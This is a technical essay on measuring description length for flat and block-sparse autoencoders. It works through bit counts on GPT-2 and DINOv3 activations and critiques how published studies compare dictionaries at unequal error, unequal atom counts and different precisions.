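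The fairest comparison is between the two numbered codes, where the block code saves 910 bits per token. It does so by sending a sixth as many names. The names themselves are about the same length, 9.1 bits for an atom and 8.9 for a block, because both dictionaries activate one latent in about 205.

The saving depends only on G, s and b, so a block dictionary fitted to random noise would need the same 179 bits. Support bits are evidence about a network only when we compare them at equal reconstruction error. The ratio of six applies only to the support bits. Both codes must also send 120 coefficients, which add the same number of bits to each code at equal precision.

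This comparison also depends on which quantity is matched. Naming 20 active atoms in a flat dictionary takes 231 bits, compared with 179 bits for 20 blocks in the block dictionary, because the flat dictionary has six times as many latents to choose from. With 179 bits for the support alone, the flat code can name 15 atoms, while the block code can name 20 blocks containing 120 coordinates.

### Supports that do not fit the groups

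A block code can represent 2^179 supports, while there are about 2^1,089 sets of 120 atoms. It saves bits only if the supports that the activations require are among those it can represent.

Suppose an activation contains 120 one-dimensional features, each in a different block. The block code must then name 120 active blocks, which takes 777 bits, and send 720 coordinates. With numbered sets, its coding complexity is 720 + 777 = 1,497, compared with 120 + 1,089 = 1,209 for the flat code. The block code's disadvantage grows if each coefficient takes more than one bit. If it keeps only 20 blocks, it sends fewer bits but loses most of the features.

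The theory of Baraniuk and colleagues predicts something similar. Their guarantees still hold for signals that depart slightly from the assumed structure. For an arbitrary signal, however, assuming the structure no longer reduces the number of measurements needed, and the error still depends on how well a structured signal can approximate the true one.

Partly correct groups can still reduce error. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, 64 of 512 coefficients were nonzero and formed four unbroken runs, and each method estimated the coefficients from 160 noisy measurements. The group Lasso, a regression method that penalizes whole groups, used groups of fixed size that did not line up with the runs. In the trial they display, its relative error was between 0.26 and 0.48, depending on the group size. The ordinary Lasso had an error of 0.87, and a greedy method that ignored group structure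 had 0.99. Their own greedy method, whose code favored runs of any length and position, had an error of 0.02. They attribute the group Lasso's remaining error to the poor fit of its groups. Some of it may instead come from shrinkage, since the group Lasso shrinks coefficients and their greedy method doesn't.

Using the wrong groups can also produce more error than using no groups. Dhillon and colleagues simulated 20 prediction tasks with 2,000 features and 100 observations, and gave each task four useful features. When all tasks shared the same four, the all-or-nothing code had a test error of 0.08, and the code that treated tasks separately had 0.11. When each task had its own four, the all-or-nothing error rose to 0.36, compared with 0.13 for separate tasks. The code that named a group and then its members had an error of 0.08 with shared features and 0.17 with separate ones. Compared with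 treating tasks separately, the all-or-nothing code therefore reduced error slightly when tasks shared features and increased it much more when they did not, although the sizes of these effects are specific to the simulation.

### Flat supports whose atoms fire together

The count of 1,089 bits is based on the assumption that every set of 120 atoms is equally likely, so it is too high for a flat dictionary whose atoms tend to fire together. In the extreme case where the atoms always fire in the same groups of six, a sender can name the support in 179 bits, the same as for a block dictionary, once the receiver knows the groups. Specifying how 24,576 atoms divide into 4,096 groups of six takes about 241,000 bits. The sender transmits these only once, which adds less than 0.001 bits per token over the 300 million training tokens.

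Huang and colleagues include a code general enough to cover such cases. Let z_j be 1 if coefficient j is active and 0 otherwise. Given a joint probability for the whole pattern, the support costs

cl(F) = −log₂ P(z₁, …, z_p).

If the probabilities are correct, the average code length is the joint entropy of the pattern. This is never more than the sum of the entropies of the individual z_j, and it is less whenever they are dependent. The difference is the average number of extra bits used by a code that encodes each atom separately.

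Naming groups can save bits even when the atoms in a group don't always fire together. Suppose each group of six atoms is active on one token in 205, and each atom in an active group fires with probability 0.9. An average token then has about 108 active atoms. Coding the atoms independently takes about 1,001 bits, while naming the active groups and then the atoms in them that didn't fire takes about 239. If the atoms fire with probability 0.5, the figures are 607 and 302.

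Fixed groups are also unnecessary. Another code in the same paper places the coefficients on a graph and uses few bits to move to a neighbor. With at most two neighbors per atom, encoding a connected run takes log₂ p bits for the starting point and 3 bits for each atom in the run. Six adjacent atoms among 24,576 therefore take 32.6 bits, compared with 93.5 if each is named separately. This code suits an SAE that tiles a curve and activates several neighboring atoms at each point. The runs overlap as the feature's value changes, so no division into separate blocks would describe them.

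Trained SAEs can have such correlations. In the synthetic experiments of Bhalla and colleagues, atoms that were active together formed groups that matched the manifolds. This suggests that 1,089 bits is too high for at least some flat dictionaries, but it doesn't show how much too high it is for the GPT-2 example.

The same objection applies to the 179 bits for the block dictionary. Blocks for related features may fire together, and some blocks are more common than others. Fel and colleagues derive their penalty on block L0 from a model that rules out such dependence. Each block is active independently with probability π, and an active block's coordinates are spread evenly over a ball of radius R. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the most probable code minimizes half the squared error plus a fixed price for every active block:

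λ = σ²·ln[((1 − π)/π)·vol(ball)].

The volume accounts for position within the block, and the ratio (1 − π)/π accounts for switching the block on. With 20 of 4,096 blocks active, the ratio contributes 7.7 bits, most of the 8.9 bits per block that counting gives. A block adds the same number of bits whichever other blocks are active, so this method can't use fewer bits for blocks that usually occur together.

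A fair comparison would therefore use the same kind of coder for both dictionaries. The coder could fit a model of which latents fire together on one set of tokens, then count support bits on another. The full joint distribution can't be estimated for so many latents, so any practical coder will capture only some of the dependence. On average, its bit count is an upper limit on the bits needed to encode the supports. A better code for one dictionary can shrink the gap between the two upper limits or change its sign.

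## Description length for flat sparse autoencoders, and what it implies for groups

A full bit count includes the bits for the coefficients as well as those for the support, and dictionaries should be compared at the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues introduced this count to SAEs at a 2024 NeurIPS workshop on compression. They focused mainly on flat dictionaries and mentioned group sparsity only in passing, but their reasoning extends to blocks.

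### The communication game

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a way of sending a network's activations to a friend with the two-part code described earlier. The friend accepts some loss ε, which can limit either the reconstruction error or how much worse the network predicts when the reconstructions replace its true activations. The minimal description length is then

MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε,

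where DL is the number of bits in the codes and the decoder together. The error stays fixed while width and L0 both vary, so the definition can compare SAEs of different widths, which the L0 plot does badly.

They give a simple upper bound on the length of one code:

DL ≲ L0·(B + log₂ D),

with D latents and B bits per coefficient. Doubling the width adds one bit to the name of each active latent. At D = 25,000 and B = 7, an active latent takes 21.6 bits, so doubling the width shortens the code only if it lowers L0 by more than about 4.4%.

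The bound treats all latents as equally likely to be active. Measuring a trained SAE instead involves rounding the coefficients into bins, estimating how often each latent falls into each bin (including zero), and adding up the entropies of all the latents. For example, if a latent is active on 1% of tokens and has 32 equally common values when active, reporting whether it is active takes 0.08 bits per token, and reporting its value takes another 0.05.

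### The GPT-2 figures

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound with an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They compare this SAE with sending the raw activation and with a "one-hot" dictionary that has a separate latent for every activation. They set B = 7, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit.

| Code | L0 | Latents | Published bits per token | Bits by their own bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
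| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One-hot | 1 | 50,257^128 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The one-hot dictionary has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, so identifying one entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. When a reader asked online where the reported 13,993 came from, the authors replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by the 7 bits used for a coefficient. Their bound adds those 7 bits, which gives 2,006. They also pointed out that 1,999 bits alone is still more than the SAE's code takes. The SAE's code is therefore still the shortest, but the corrected one-hot code is now second rather than last, at less than half the length of the raw activation.

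The one-hot figure also leaves out the decoder. That is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 latents, but not for one with more latents than the dataset has tokens. Suppose a dictionary stored each activation from a dataset of 300 million tokens as its own latent. Identifying a latent would take 28 bits. Each latent would also need 768 numbers in the decoder, and because it would serve only one token, the decoder would add 5,376 bits per token at 7 bits per number. The total of 5,404 bits is slightly more than sending the activations directly. A count that omits the decoder would include only the 28 bits, so it is unreliable for very wide dictionaries.

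A larger problem is that the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes are lossless apart from rounding. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair, but it may account for most of the difference in description length. If each entry of the raw activation is allowed an error of 7% of its variance, the Gaussian formula gives ½·log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits per entry, or 1,473 bits in total. Other distributions with the same variance need no more bits than this, and correlations between entries can only reduce the total. So an ideal coder with no dictionary could match the SAE's error with at most 5% more bits than the SAE's 1,405.

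The SAE's code also shrinks, to about 1,100 bits, if the sender transmits one index for the whole set of 65 active latents instead of listing each one. The illustration doesn't show whether the SAE compresses GPT-2's activations better than a dense code, because that depends on how far the true dense figure lies below 1,473 bits.

### Handwritten digits at a fixed error

Ayonrinde and colleagues did hold the error fixed in an experiment on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so some images can use more latents than others. They compared combinations of width and L0 that reached the same mean squared error on the test set, 0.0150. Rounding the coefficients to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001, roughly as much as the error already varied between the SAEs.

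Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long descriptions because each input required many coefficients. Their latents looked like small fragments of digits or, at the extreme, like the dense patterns that principal component analysis produces. Very wide SAEs had a low L0 but needed many bits to identify the active latents, which looked more like whole digits from the dataset. Description length was shortest between these extremes, where the latents resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

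This result is encouraging because strokes are a sensible way to break up a digit, and neither L0 nor reconstruction error alone would have picked them out. It also agrees with earlier synthetic experiments, cited in the paper, in which an entropy measure dipped when the dictionary had the correct number of features. But the MNIST SAEs were trained on pixels rather than on a network's activations, and the latents were judged by looking at samples.

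The entropy formula also omits the decoder, which matters more for MNIST than for web text because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Each latent's decoder vector has 784 numbers, one per pixel, so at 16 bits per number, every 1,000 latents would add about 209 bits per image. Including these bits would favor narrower SAEs and could move the reported minimum.

### When splitting a feature saves bits

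Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that description length also discourages unnecessary feature splitting. In their example, two features A and B are each either present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each, and when both features are present it adds the two directions together. A second SAE has three latents that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both. The two SAEs have the same reconstruction error. If the features occur with probabilities p_A and p_B, and together with probability p_AB, then

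- two latents have an average L0 of p_A + p_B and take H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits
- three latents have an average L0 of p_A + p_B − p_AB and take H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB) bits.

Here H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. Splitting therefore lowers L0 if A and B ever occur together. The table shows how splitting changes the number of bits when each feature is present on 10% of tokens.

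| Tokens with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

For independent features, splitting lowers L0 but lengthens the description. Splitting starts to shorten the description when the features occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16.

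The preference comes entirely from coding each latent separately. Both SAEs describe the same four states (neither feature, A alone, B alone, both), so a coder that modeled the latents jointly would need the same number of bits for either SAE (0.848 in the last row). Separate coding uses extra bits when latents depend on one another, so among dictionaries that carry the same information, the one whose latents are closest to independent has the shortest description length.

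That goal is reasonable, but it does almost nothing to discourage tiling. Suppose the circle of radius 1 from the earlier example is present on 1% of tokens. Sixty-four nonnegative latents, each covering an equal arc, take 0.141 bits per token when coded separately. A single latent that stores the angle in 6 bits also takes 0.141. Coding the 64 latents separately ignores the fact that only one can be active at a time, but each is active so rarely that this adds almost no bits.

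*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) later claims that switching from sparsity to description length solves three problems for SAEs: undesired feature splitting, the choice of width, and explanations that are not unique. The claim about splitting is too broad. The two-feature example supports it when the features are on or off and nearly independent, but doesn't extend to a continuous feature, which is where blocks are supposed to help.

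### Independent additivity, trees and groups

Coding the latents separately makes sense even if a joint coder uses fewer bits, because people read them separately. If independent additivity holds, the explanations of the active latents add up, so their lengths should too.

Without a restriction such as independent additivity, the shortest message would explain nothing about the activations. A sender could transmit the text itself in at most 15.6 bits per token, and a receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could compute every activation exactly. This requirement excludes that scheme because, in a nonlinear decoder such as GPT-2, the effect of one part of the message depends on the other parts.

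Ayonrinde and colleagues treat independent additivity as following immediately from a linear decoder, which adds one vector for each active latent. But adding the vectors separately doesn't guarantee that their explanations can be understood separately. If Monday lies at angle zero on the weekday ring, Tuesday has coordinates of about (0.62, 0.78), and a reader can't interpret either number without the other. The pair does have a meaning, which can be added to the explanation of another feature, such as the text being a news report, without changing that explanation. Independent additivity can therefore hold between blocks but fail within them, which is the best reason to read a block as a single unit.

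Ayonrinde and colleagues consider dictionaries whose latents form trees, where a child latent can be active only if its parent is. Each child has a single path to its root, so a reader can study one tree at a time, as a multidimensional feature. They describe a group-sparse autoencoder, whose subspaces are densely active together, as a particularly interesting case.

In a tree, the sender reports a child only when its parent is active, so the child's cost is a conditional entropy. Suppose a parent stands for "animal" and is active on 10% of tokens, and its child stands for "bird" and is active on half of those. The tree takes

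H(p_animal) + p_animal·H(p_bird given animal) = 0.469 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.569 bits per token.

A conventional SAE would use separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together. Encoding these latents takes 0.573 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that the tree always takes fewer bits, and it does here, but by less than 1%. The tree's average L0 is 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the conventional SAE, so a researcher who minimized L0 would reject the tree.

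The saving is much larger when latents fire together. Suppose an SAE has one latent for all animals and another for birds. Coding the two separately would take 0.755 bits, because separate coding doesn't use the fact that every bird is an animal.

Blocks are the extreme case because once the receiver knows that a block is active, the on/off state of its atoms has zero conditional entropy, and only their values remain to be sent. In the running GPT-2 example, an average block is active on one token in 205. Reporting whether it is active takes 0.045 bits per token, while reporting this separately for all six of its atoms would take 0.27 bits.

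Conditional entropy can also shorten the code for the values. If a one-dimensional feature lies along the diagonal of a two-coordinate block, its two coordinates are always equal, so coding them separately sends the same number twice. Conditioning the second coordinate on the first removes this repetition. On the circle, coding each coordinate separately took up to 9.7 bits. Coding the first coordinate and then the second given the first takes at most 6.8 bits, the same as listing the occupied cells. Conditioning also makes the bit count depend much less on how training happened to orient the atoms within the block.

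The probabilities are hard to estimate. With only 16 bins per axis, a six-coordinate block has about 16.8 million cells. An average block in the GPT-2 example is active on about 1.5 million of the 300 million training tokens, so most cells would be empty even if the feature filled the whole block. A practical coder needs a simpler model of the coordinates, and its bit count will depend partly on how well that model fits.

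### The bound applied to GPT-2 blocks

For s active blocks of b coordinates each, the fixed-precision bound becomes

DL ≲ s·(log₂ G + b·B).

Each active block needs one index and b coefficients. The table uses this count to compare the 4,096 blocks of Dalili and Mahdavi with a flat dictionary that has the same number of atoms (24,576) and active coefficients (120). Block coefficients get 8 bits each because they can be negative, and the nonnegative flat coefficients get 7.

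| Bits per token | Flat, L0 = 120 | Blocks, 20 active |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,750 | 240 |
| Coefficients | 840 | 960 |
| Total | 2,590 | 1,200 |
| Total if the sender numbers the supports | 1,929 | 1,139 |

The block code is less than half as long as the flat code according to the bound, and about 40% shorter when each sender numbers the possible supports instead of listing the active latents. All of the saving comes from using fewer bits to identify which latents are active.

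An active block takes 12 + 48 = 60 bits and an active flat latent takes 21.6, so a block saves bits only if it replaces at least three flat latents. A one-dimensional feature that one flat latent could represent takes almost three times as many bits in a block of six.

We can also match the two dictionaries by total bits, counting how many flat latents the sender could send with the bits the block code uses. This is a third option besides matching at 20 active latents or at 120 coefficients. The number of flat latents depends heavily on precision. In the table, each flat coefficient again gets one bit less than a block coordinate because it has no sign.

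| Bits per block coordinate | Total bits for 20 blocks | Flat L0 with the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 480 | 31 |
| 4 | 720 | 41 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 56 |
| 16 | 2,160 | 73 |

At low precision, the names of the active latents take most of the bits in the flat code, so the matching number of coefficients is closer to 20. As precision rises, the coefficients take more bits than the names, and the matching number moves toward 120. At any of these precisions, allowing the flat dictionary 120 coefficients gives it more bits than the block dictionary.

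The flat dictionary uses some of those bits to preserve GPT-2's predictions better. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how well GPT-2 predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, on a scale where 100% means no loss and 0% matches replacing the activations with zeros. The block dictionary scored 98.7% and the flat SAEs 99.6% to 99.7%. The totals of 1,200 and 2,590 bits were therefore measured at different errors, whereas minimum description lengths should be compared at the same error. A flat SAE with fewer active latents might score 98.7% with far fewer than 2,590 bits.

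### Choosing the precision

The bound doesn't determine B. A sender can always shorten the message by rounding more coarsely, and the formula doesn't account for the extra error. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this in their full procedure by first fixing an error limit ε, then reducing the precision until the error exceeds it. For their GPT-2 figures, they skip this step and assume 7 bits.

The choice of B matters more for blocks than for flat codes. Coefficients account for 80% of the block code's 1,200 bits but only a third of the flat code's 2,590, so changing B by one bit changes the first total by 10% and the second by about 5%. Using the same B for every coordinate also wastes bits if some directions in a block vary much less than others, as they would when a six-dimensional block holds a two-dimensional feature. Fel and colleagues later extended the count to blocks, using code lengths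 that depend on the permitted distortion.

Other recent work has kept the precision fixed. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses an SAE with 4,096 latents to compress the activations that one model sends to another, so the sender and receiver in the communication game are actual models. Each active coefficient takes a 12-bit index and a 16-bit value, which is the bound of Ayonrinde and colleagues with B = 16. A fixed B is easier to defend here because the sender actually transmits 16-bit numbers.

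*Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) counts the bits needed to number every code that a TopK SAE could produce, including those it never does. For W latents, at most k of them active, and q bits per value, this is

log₂ Σ C(W, i)·(2^q − 1)^i, summed over i from 0 to k.

The flat GPT-2 dictionary would need 1,928 bits at q = 7, almost the same as the 1,929 in the table above. The experiments then used SAEs trained only for reconstruction and measured how many bits they needed to support every task in a fixed family at a given prediction error. That number rose only slightly as the permitted error fell. An encoder that matched each noisy observation to the nearest known prototype could meet the same error targets with just enough bits to identify the prototype. The bits an SAE needs for a set of tasks can therefore exceed what the tasks require, and observation noise alone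 doesn't explain the excess.

### Shorter descriptions and easier reading

Ayonrinde and colleagues hope that description length can stand in for slow human ratings of clarity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to prefer it to L0. They call a count of entities "parsimony" and warn that such a count treats very simple and highly complex objects alike, and that it is often unclear what counts as one entity. Block L0 has this problem. Description length assigns more bits to a subspace than to a direction, but nobody has shown that the extra bits match the extra effort of reading a subspace.

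Description length also doesn't measure whether a latent has a single meaning. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) treats polysemanticity, the tendency of one latent to represent several unrelated features, as a third quantity alongside code length and error. A polysemantic block can save bits. If two unrelated features usually occur on the same tokens, putting both in one block lets the sender name one block instead of two, but anyone interpreting the block has to work out that it represents two features.

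Description length can help with a different problem, the choice between codes that L0 and error rank equally. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a later post that builds on the description-length proposal, gives an example with three atoms, where the third equals the second minus α times the first:

d₁ + d₂ = (1 + α)·d₁ + d₃.

Both sides have an L0 of 2 and give the same reconstruction, but the reader looks up different latents for each. The post found three latents in a published SAE for the language model Gemma 2 that approximately fit this pattern. Explanations of one pair were about symbols, and those of the other were about expressing inability.

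The proposed solution is to choose the code whose coefficients are more common and so take fewer bits. With α = 3, the first latent would need a coefficient of either 1 or 4. If it equals 1 on a quarter of the tokens where it is active and 4 on one in 64, the two coefficients take 2 and 6 bits respectively. But in the Gemma example, α is only 0.01. The coefficients are 1 and 1.01, which most rounding schemes would treat as equal, so the choice depends on how common the second and third latents are. The more common latent takes fewer bits but doesn't necessarily have the better explanation.

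A block dictionary has a similar ambiguity when the subspaces of two active blocks share a direction. Moving part of the activation along that direction from one block to the other changes the position in both, but leaves block L0 and the reconstruction unchanged. The more common pair of positions would have the shorter description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open problem to ensure that an SAE picks out latents that affect the network's behavior.

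## A four-part bit count for block dictionaries on DINOv3

Fel and colleagues extended description length to blocks to compare block sizes on DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model. The version they study divides each image into 196 patches, which play the role of tokens, and computes an activation of 768 numbers for each. They conclude that blocks of two to four coordinates describe these activations in fewer bits than single directions do. Their formula improves on the count for flat SAEs by including the bits needed to encode the reconstruction error, which makes dictionaries with different errors comparable. But in their plots, larger blocks also have more atoms and more active coordinates, and some details of the formula can change which block size is best.

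### The price of an active block

The penalty on block L0 introduced earlier is based on a probability model called a spike-and-slab prior. Under this prior, each block is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike), and otherwise its b coordinates can fall anywhere in a ball of radius R (the slab).

An inactive block adds ln(1 − π) to the log prior, and an active one adds ln π − ln vol(ball). The price of switching on a block is the difference,

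ln[(1 − π)/π] + ln vol(ball),

wherever in the ball its coordinates lie.

The penalty depends on the choice of slab. Fel and colleagues note that a Gaussian slab adds a squared penalty on the coordinates, and that a Laplace distribution on the block norm leads to the group Lasso penalty, which is the sum of the block norms. The argument therefore gives stronger support for treating a block as a unit than for counting blocks.

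Using the volume also makes the number of bits depend on the units of measurement. Suppose 16 of 8,192 blocks are active and each has three coordinates. If R is 1, the formula gives 11.1 bits. If we measure the same ball in units a tenth as long, R becomes 10 and the result rises to 21.0 bits, although the activations have not changed. To get a definite number, we have to divide the ball into cells that match the accuracy the receiver needs. The four-part bit count does this by measuring each coordinate relative to the permitted error.

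The prior implies that larger blocks should have a higher penalty, since the volume grows as R to the power b. When all blocks have the same size, the penalty is the same for each and doesn't affect which ones a TopK rule selects. The prior doesn't determine the best block size, because the derivation takes the dictionary as given.

It would matter in a dictionary with blocks of several sizes. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained one on synthetic data with known features, using 128 blocks of one coordinate, 38 of two and 90 of three. Ranking the blocks by norm favored the largest, and dividing each norm by √b, where b is the block's size, favored the smallest. Subtracting a penalty proportional to b, which they call an MDL score, also failed, as did a version without TopK. They calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks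 would have given a lower loss than equal-sized blocks. Training didn't find that assignment because some features settled early in blocks of the wrong size, and moving them would have raised the loss for a long time.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues build three kinds of block-sparse featurizer (BSF), which differ in how they compute the code.

The vanilla BSF closely resembles SASA, with separate linear maps for encoding and decoding.

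The Grassmannian BSF is named after the Grassmannian, the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. Its atoms have unit length and are perpendicular within each block. The encoder takes the dot products of the decoder's atoms with the input x and multiplies them by one learned scale factor γ, so z_g = γ·D_gᵀx. Training lets the atoms drift slightly from unit length and perpendicularity, and restores both every 20 steps.

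The Group Lasso BSF subtracts a learned threshold from each block's norm and removes any block whose norm is below the threshold. It also penalizes the sum of the norms during training. The number of active blocks varies between patches, so this variant is compared with the others at the same average number.

With b = 1, each block design becomes a flat dictionary with signed coefficients. These dictionaries are the "SAEs" in the bit comparison, so each block design has its own flat baseline.

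### The four terms

The sender transmits the support, the coordinates of the active blocks, and the residual r = x − x̂, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. The receiver also needs the dictionary, whose bits are spread over the N patches it serves. The total per patch is

L = log₂ C(G, s) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N.

The first term numbers the possible sets of s active blocks, as in the earlier examples.

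The code term applies the Gaussian rate to each block's variances along its principal axes:

L(code) = Σ_g p_g Σ_j ½·log₂(σ²_gj/δ), counting only positive terms.

Here p_g is the fraction of patches on which block g is active, σ²_gj is the variance of its code along axis j when the block is active, and δ is the permitted distortion. The Gaussian rate ignores the shape of a feature, so it gives a block that holds a ring as many bits as one whose values form a Gaussian cloud with the same variances. The term may therefore overstate the number of bits a block needs.

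The residual term applies the same rate to the residual's variances λ_a along its 768 principal axes:

L(residual) = Σ_a ½·log₂(λ_a/δ), counting only positive terms.

A dictionary that reconstructs poorly leaves a residual with larger variances, which takes more bits to encode. Without a dictionary, the whole activation is residual, and the formula gives the bit count of an ordinary dense code.

Finally, the dictionary takes

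L(dictionary)/N = ½·G·b·(d − b)·log₂ N / N bits per patch.

Specifying a b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes b(d − b) numbers. Each gets ½·log₂ N bits because N samples typically determine a parameter only to within about 1/√N. If N is 251 million, the number of patches in ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, a dictionary of 32,768 atoms adds about 1.4 bits per patch. With only a million patches, it would add about 250 bits per patch.

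For their plots, Fel and colleagues replace the rate in the code and residual terms with ½·log₂(1 + variance/δ). This makes the best block size less sensitive to small changes in δ. It also gives some bits to axes whose variance is below δ, which get none under the original formula. The six-coordinate block in the opening section, with variances of 16, 4, 1, ¼, ¼ and ¼ and δ = 1, takes 3 bits under the original formula and 4.2 under the smooth one.

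### How much error to permit

Fel and colleagues chose the distortion by testing how much damage to the activations some visual tasks tolerate. They rounded every entry of a patch's activation to a multiple of a step size, and tried 13 step sizes from 0 to 7. They then passed the rounded activations to linear classifiers, or probes, trained only on the original activations.

Image classification and segmentation, which labels each patch of a scene, were essentially unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. The main results set δ to 20% of a reference variance, to match the R² of about 0.8, and the appendix also covers 10%, 5% and 1%.

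Basing δ on the tasks is easier to justify than choosing an arbitrary number of bits per coefficient. But rounding and sparse reconstruction damage activations in different ways. If the entries are roughly Gaussian with unit variance, rounding with a step of about 1.5 gives a squared error of about 20% of the variance and sets more than half of the entries to zero. These errors are spread across all 768 entries, so a probe that adds up many entries averages much of the error out. A sparse dictionary can omit an entire weak feature. If a task depends on that feature, a reconstruction with an R² of 0.8 could hurt performance much more than rounding with the same error.

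Running the same fixed probes on dictionary reconstructions would test this directly. Fel and colleagues trained new probes on the dictionaries' codes. These probes outperformed probes on the raw activations at classification and came close at segmentation and depth. This is good evidence that the codes contain the relevant information. But a new probe can adapt to the code, so the result doesn't show how much reconstruction error the original probes would tolerate.

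### One error allowance in two terms

The formula codes both the coefficients and the residual to within δ. The receiver adds the two together, so their errors add as well.

Suppose a dictionary has an R² of 0.8, and the activations are scaled so that each of the 768 entries has variance 1 and δ is 0.2. If the residual is spread evenly, each of its axes has a variance of 0.2. The original formula assigns no bits to the residual, and omitting it already uses the entire 20% error allowance. Rounding 64 active coordinates then raises the final error to 21.7%. With 384 active coordinates, the largest number in the experiments, it would reach 30%. The original formula therefore allows rounding error on top of a residual that already fills the allowance, and the excess grows with the number of active coordinates.

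The smooth formula has the opposite effect. Its bit count is the Gaussian rate for an error of variance × δ/(variance + δ), which is always less than δ. In the same example, every residual axis takes half a bit, and its error falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The residual takes 384 bits in total, and the final error with 64 active coordinates is about 12%. So a description length labeled as 20% error can include bits for a considerably more accurate message.

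Either way, different dictionaries end up with different final errors. A sender could avoid this by rounding the coefficients first, then computing the residual and coding it to one fixed total error. The correction should be similar for two dictionaries with the same R² and the same number of active coordinates. It matters more in the published curves, where the number of active coordinates changes from point to point.

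### The sweep over block sizes

Fel and colleagues trained each featurizer on the final-layer patch activations with

- block sizes b of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 and 32
- widths G of 4,096, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 blocks
- 8, 16, 32 or 64 active blocks.

The study excludes dictionaries with more than 160,000 atoms or more than 400 active coordinates, which leaves 96 configurations for each featurizer and 288 overall. It measures the variances and firing rates on activations from the trained dictionaries, using held-out data for the residual.

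At the 20% level, the Grassmannian variant had its shortest descriptions at block sizes b between 2 and 4, for every dictionary width and number of active blocks. The best size fell somewhat as the dictionary widened. This would fit a suggestion Fel and colleagues make about reconstruction, that a wide dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks. The vanilla variant did best with 1, 2 or 3 coordinates per block. The Group Lasso variant tolerated the largest blocks and saved the most support bits, but it left a larger residual to encode.

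The paper describes the minima as shallow and the grid as coarse, and it treats the direction of the effect as more reliable than any particular value of b. The limit on atoms also excludes every block size above 4 at G = 32,768, so the widest dictionaries provide no evidence about blocks of 6 or 8.

They also applied the count to a mixture of factor analyzers, a model that covers activation space with local regions, each with its own center and subspace. It reconstructs an activation as a weighted average over the regions, so its codes are dense and its descriptions long. Keeping only the region with the largest weight shortened the descriptions substantially and barely changed R². The subspaces were the same in both cases, so a long description can result from using a dictionary inefficiently, not only from a poor dictionary.

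### Matching atoms and active coordinates

G and s stay fixed along each published curve while b grows. At G = 8,192 and s = 16, increasing b from 1 to 4 quadruples the number of atoms from 8,192 to 32,768 and the number of active coordinates from 16 to 64. The extra coordinates add bits to the code term, but the extra atoms add only about one bit per patch to the dictionary term if N is 251 million.

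The support term is also the same at every point on the curve (164 bits here), so it can't produce the dip at two to four coordinates. The dip appears because, at first, adding coordinates removes more bits from the residual than it adds to the code.

Fel and colleagues emphasize a different advantage in their argument for blocks. They call the support term the most important of the four, because identifying s blocks takes far fewer bits than identifying s·b atoms. Curves at fixed G and s don't test that reasoning. They only show how many coordinates each latent should have if a dictionary can use 16 of 8,192 latents.

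The sweep does contain configurations that match on both atoms and active coordinates. The table lists one such set.

| Block size b | Blocks G | Active blocks s | Atoms | Active coordinates | Support bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 64 | 32,768 | 64 | 664 |
| 2 | 16,384 | 32 | 32,768 | 64 | 330 |
| 4 | 8,192 | 16 | 32,768 | 64 | 164 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 32,768 | 64 | 81 |

The dictionary term is about 1.4 bits in every row, so the comparison depends on the support, coefficient and residual terms. Blocks of four use 500 fewer support bits than the flat dictionary. The flat dictionary can use any 64 atoms, so it should leave a smaller residual.

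Fel and colleagues plot the totals as curves, with one panel per width, so the four configurations appear in four different panels. Their discussion doesn't list the four totals or compare them to find the shortest. They say a script generates every figure from the trained dictionaries, so the comparison should need no new training.

If the blocks of four reach an R² of 0.8, better reconstruction can't make up for the 500 extra bits the flat dictionary needs for its support. Under the smooth formula at the 20% level, a dictionary with that R² needs at most 384 bits for its residual, so even a perfect flat reconstruction would save no more than 384 bits. Near an R² of 0.8, each extra percentage point saves about 14 bits if the residual is evenly spread, and a flat dictionary that reached 0.85 would save about 74.

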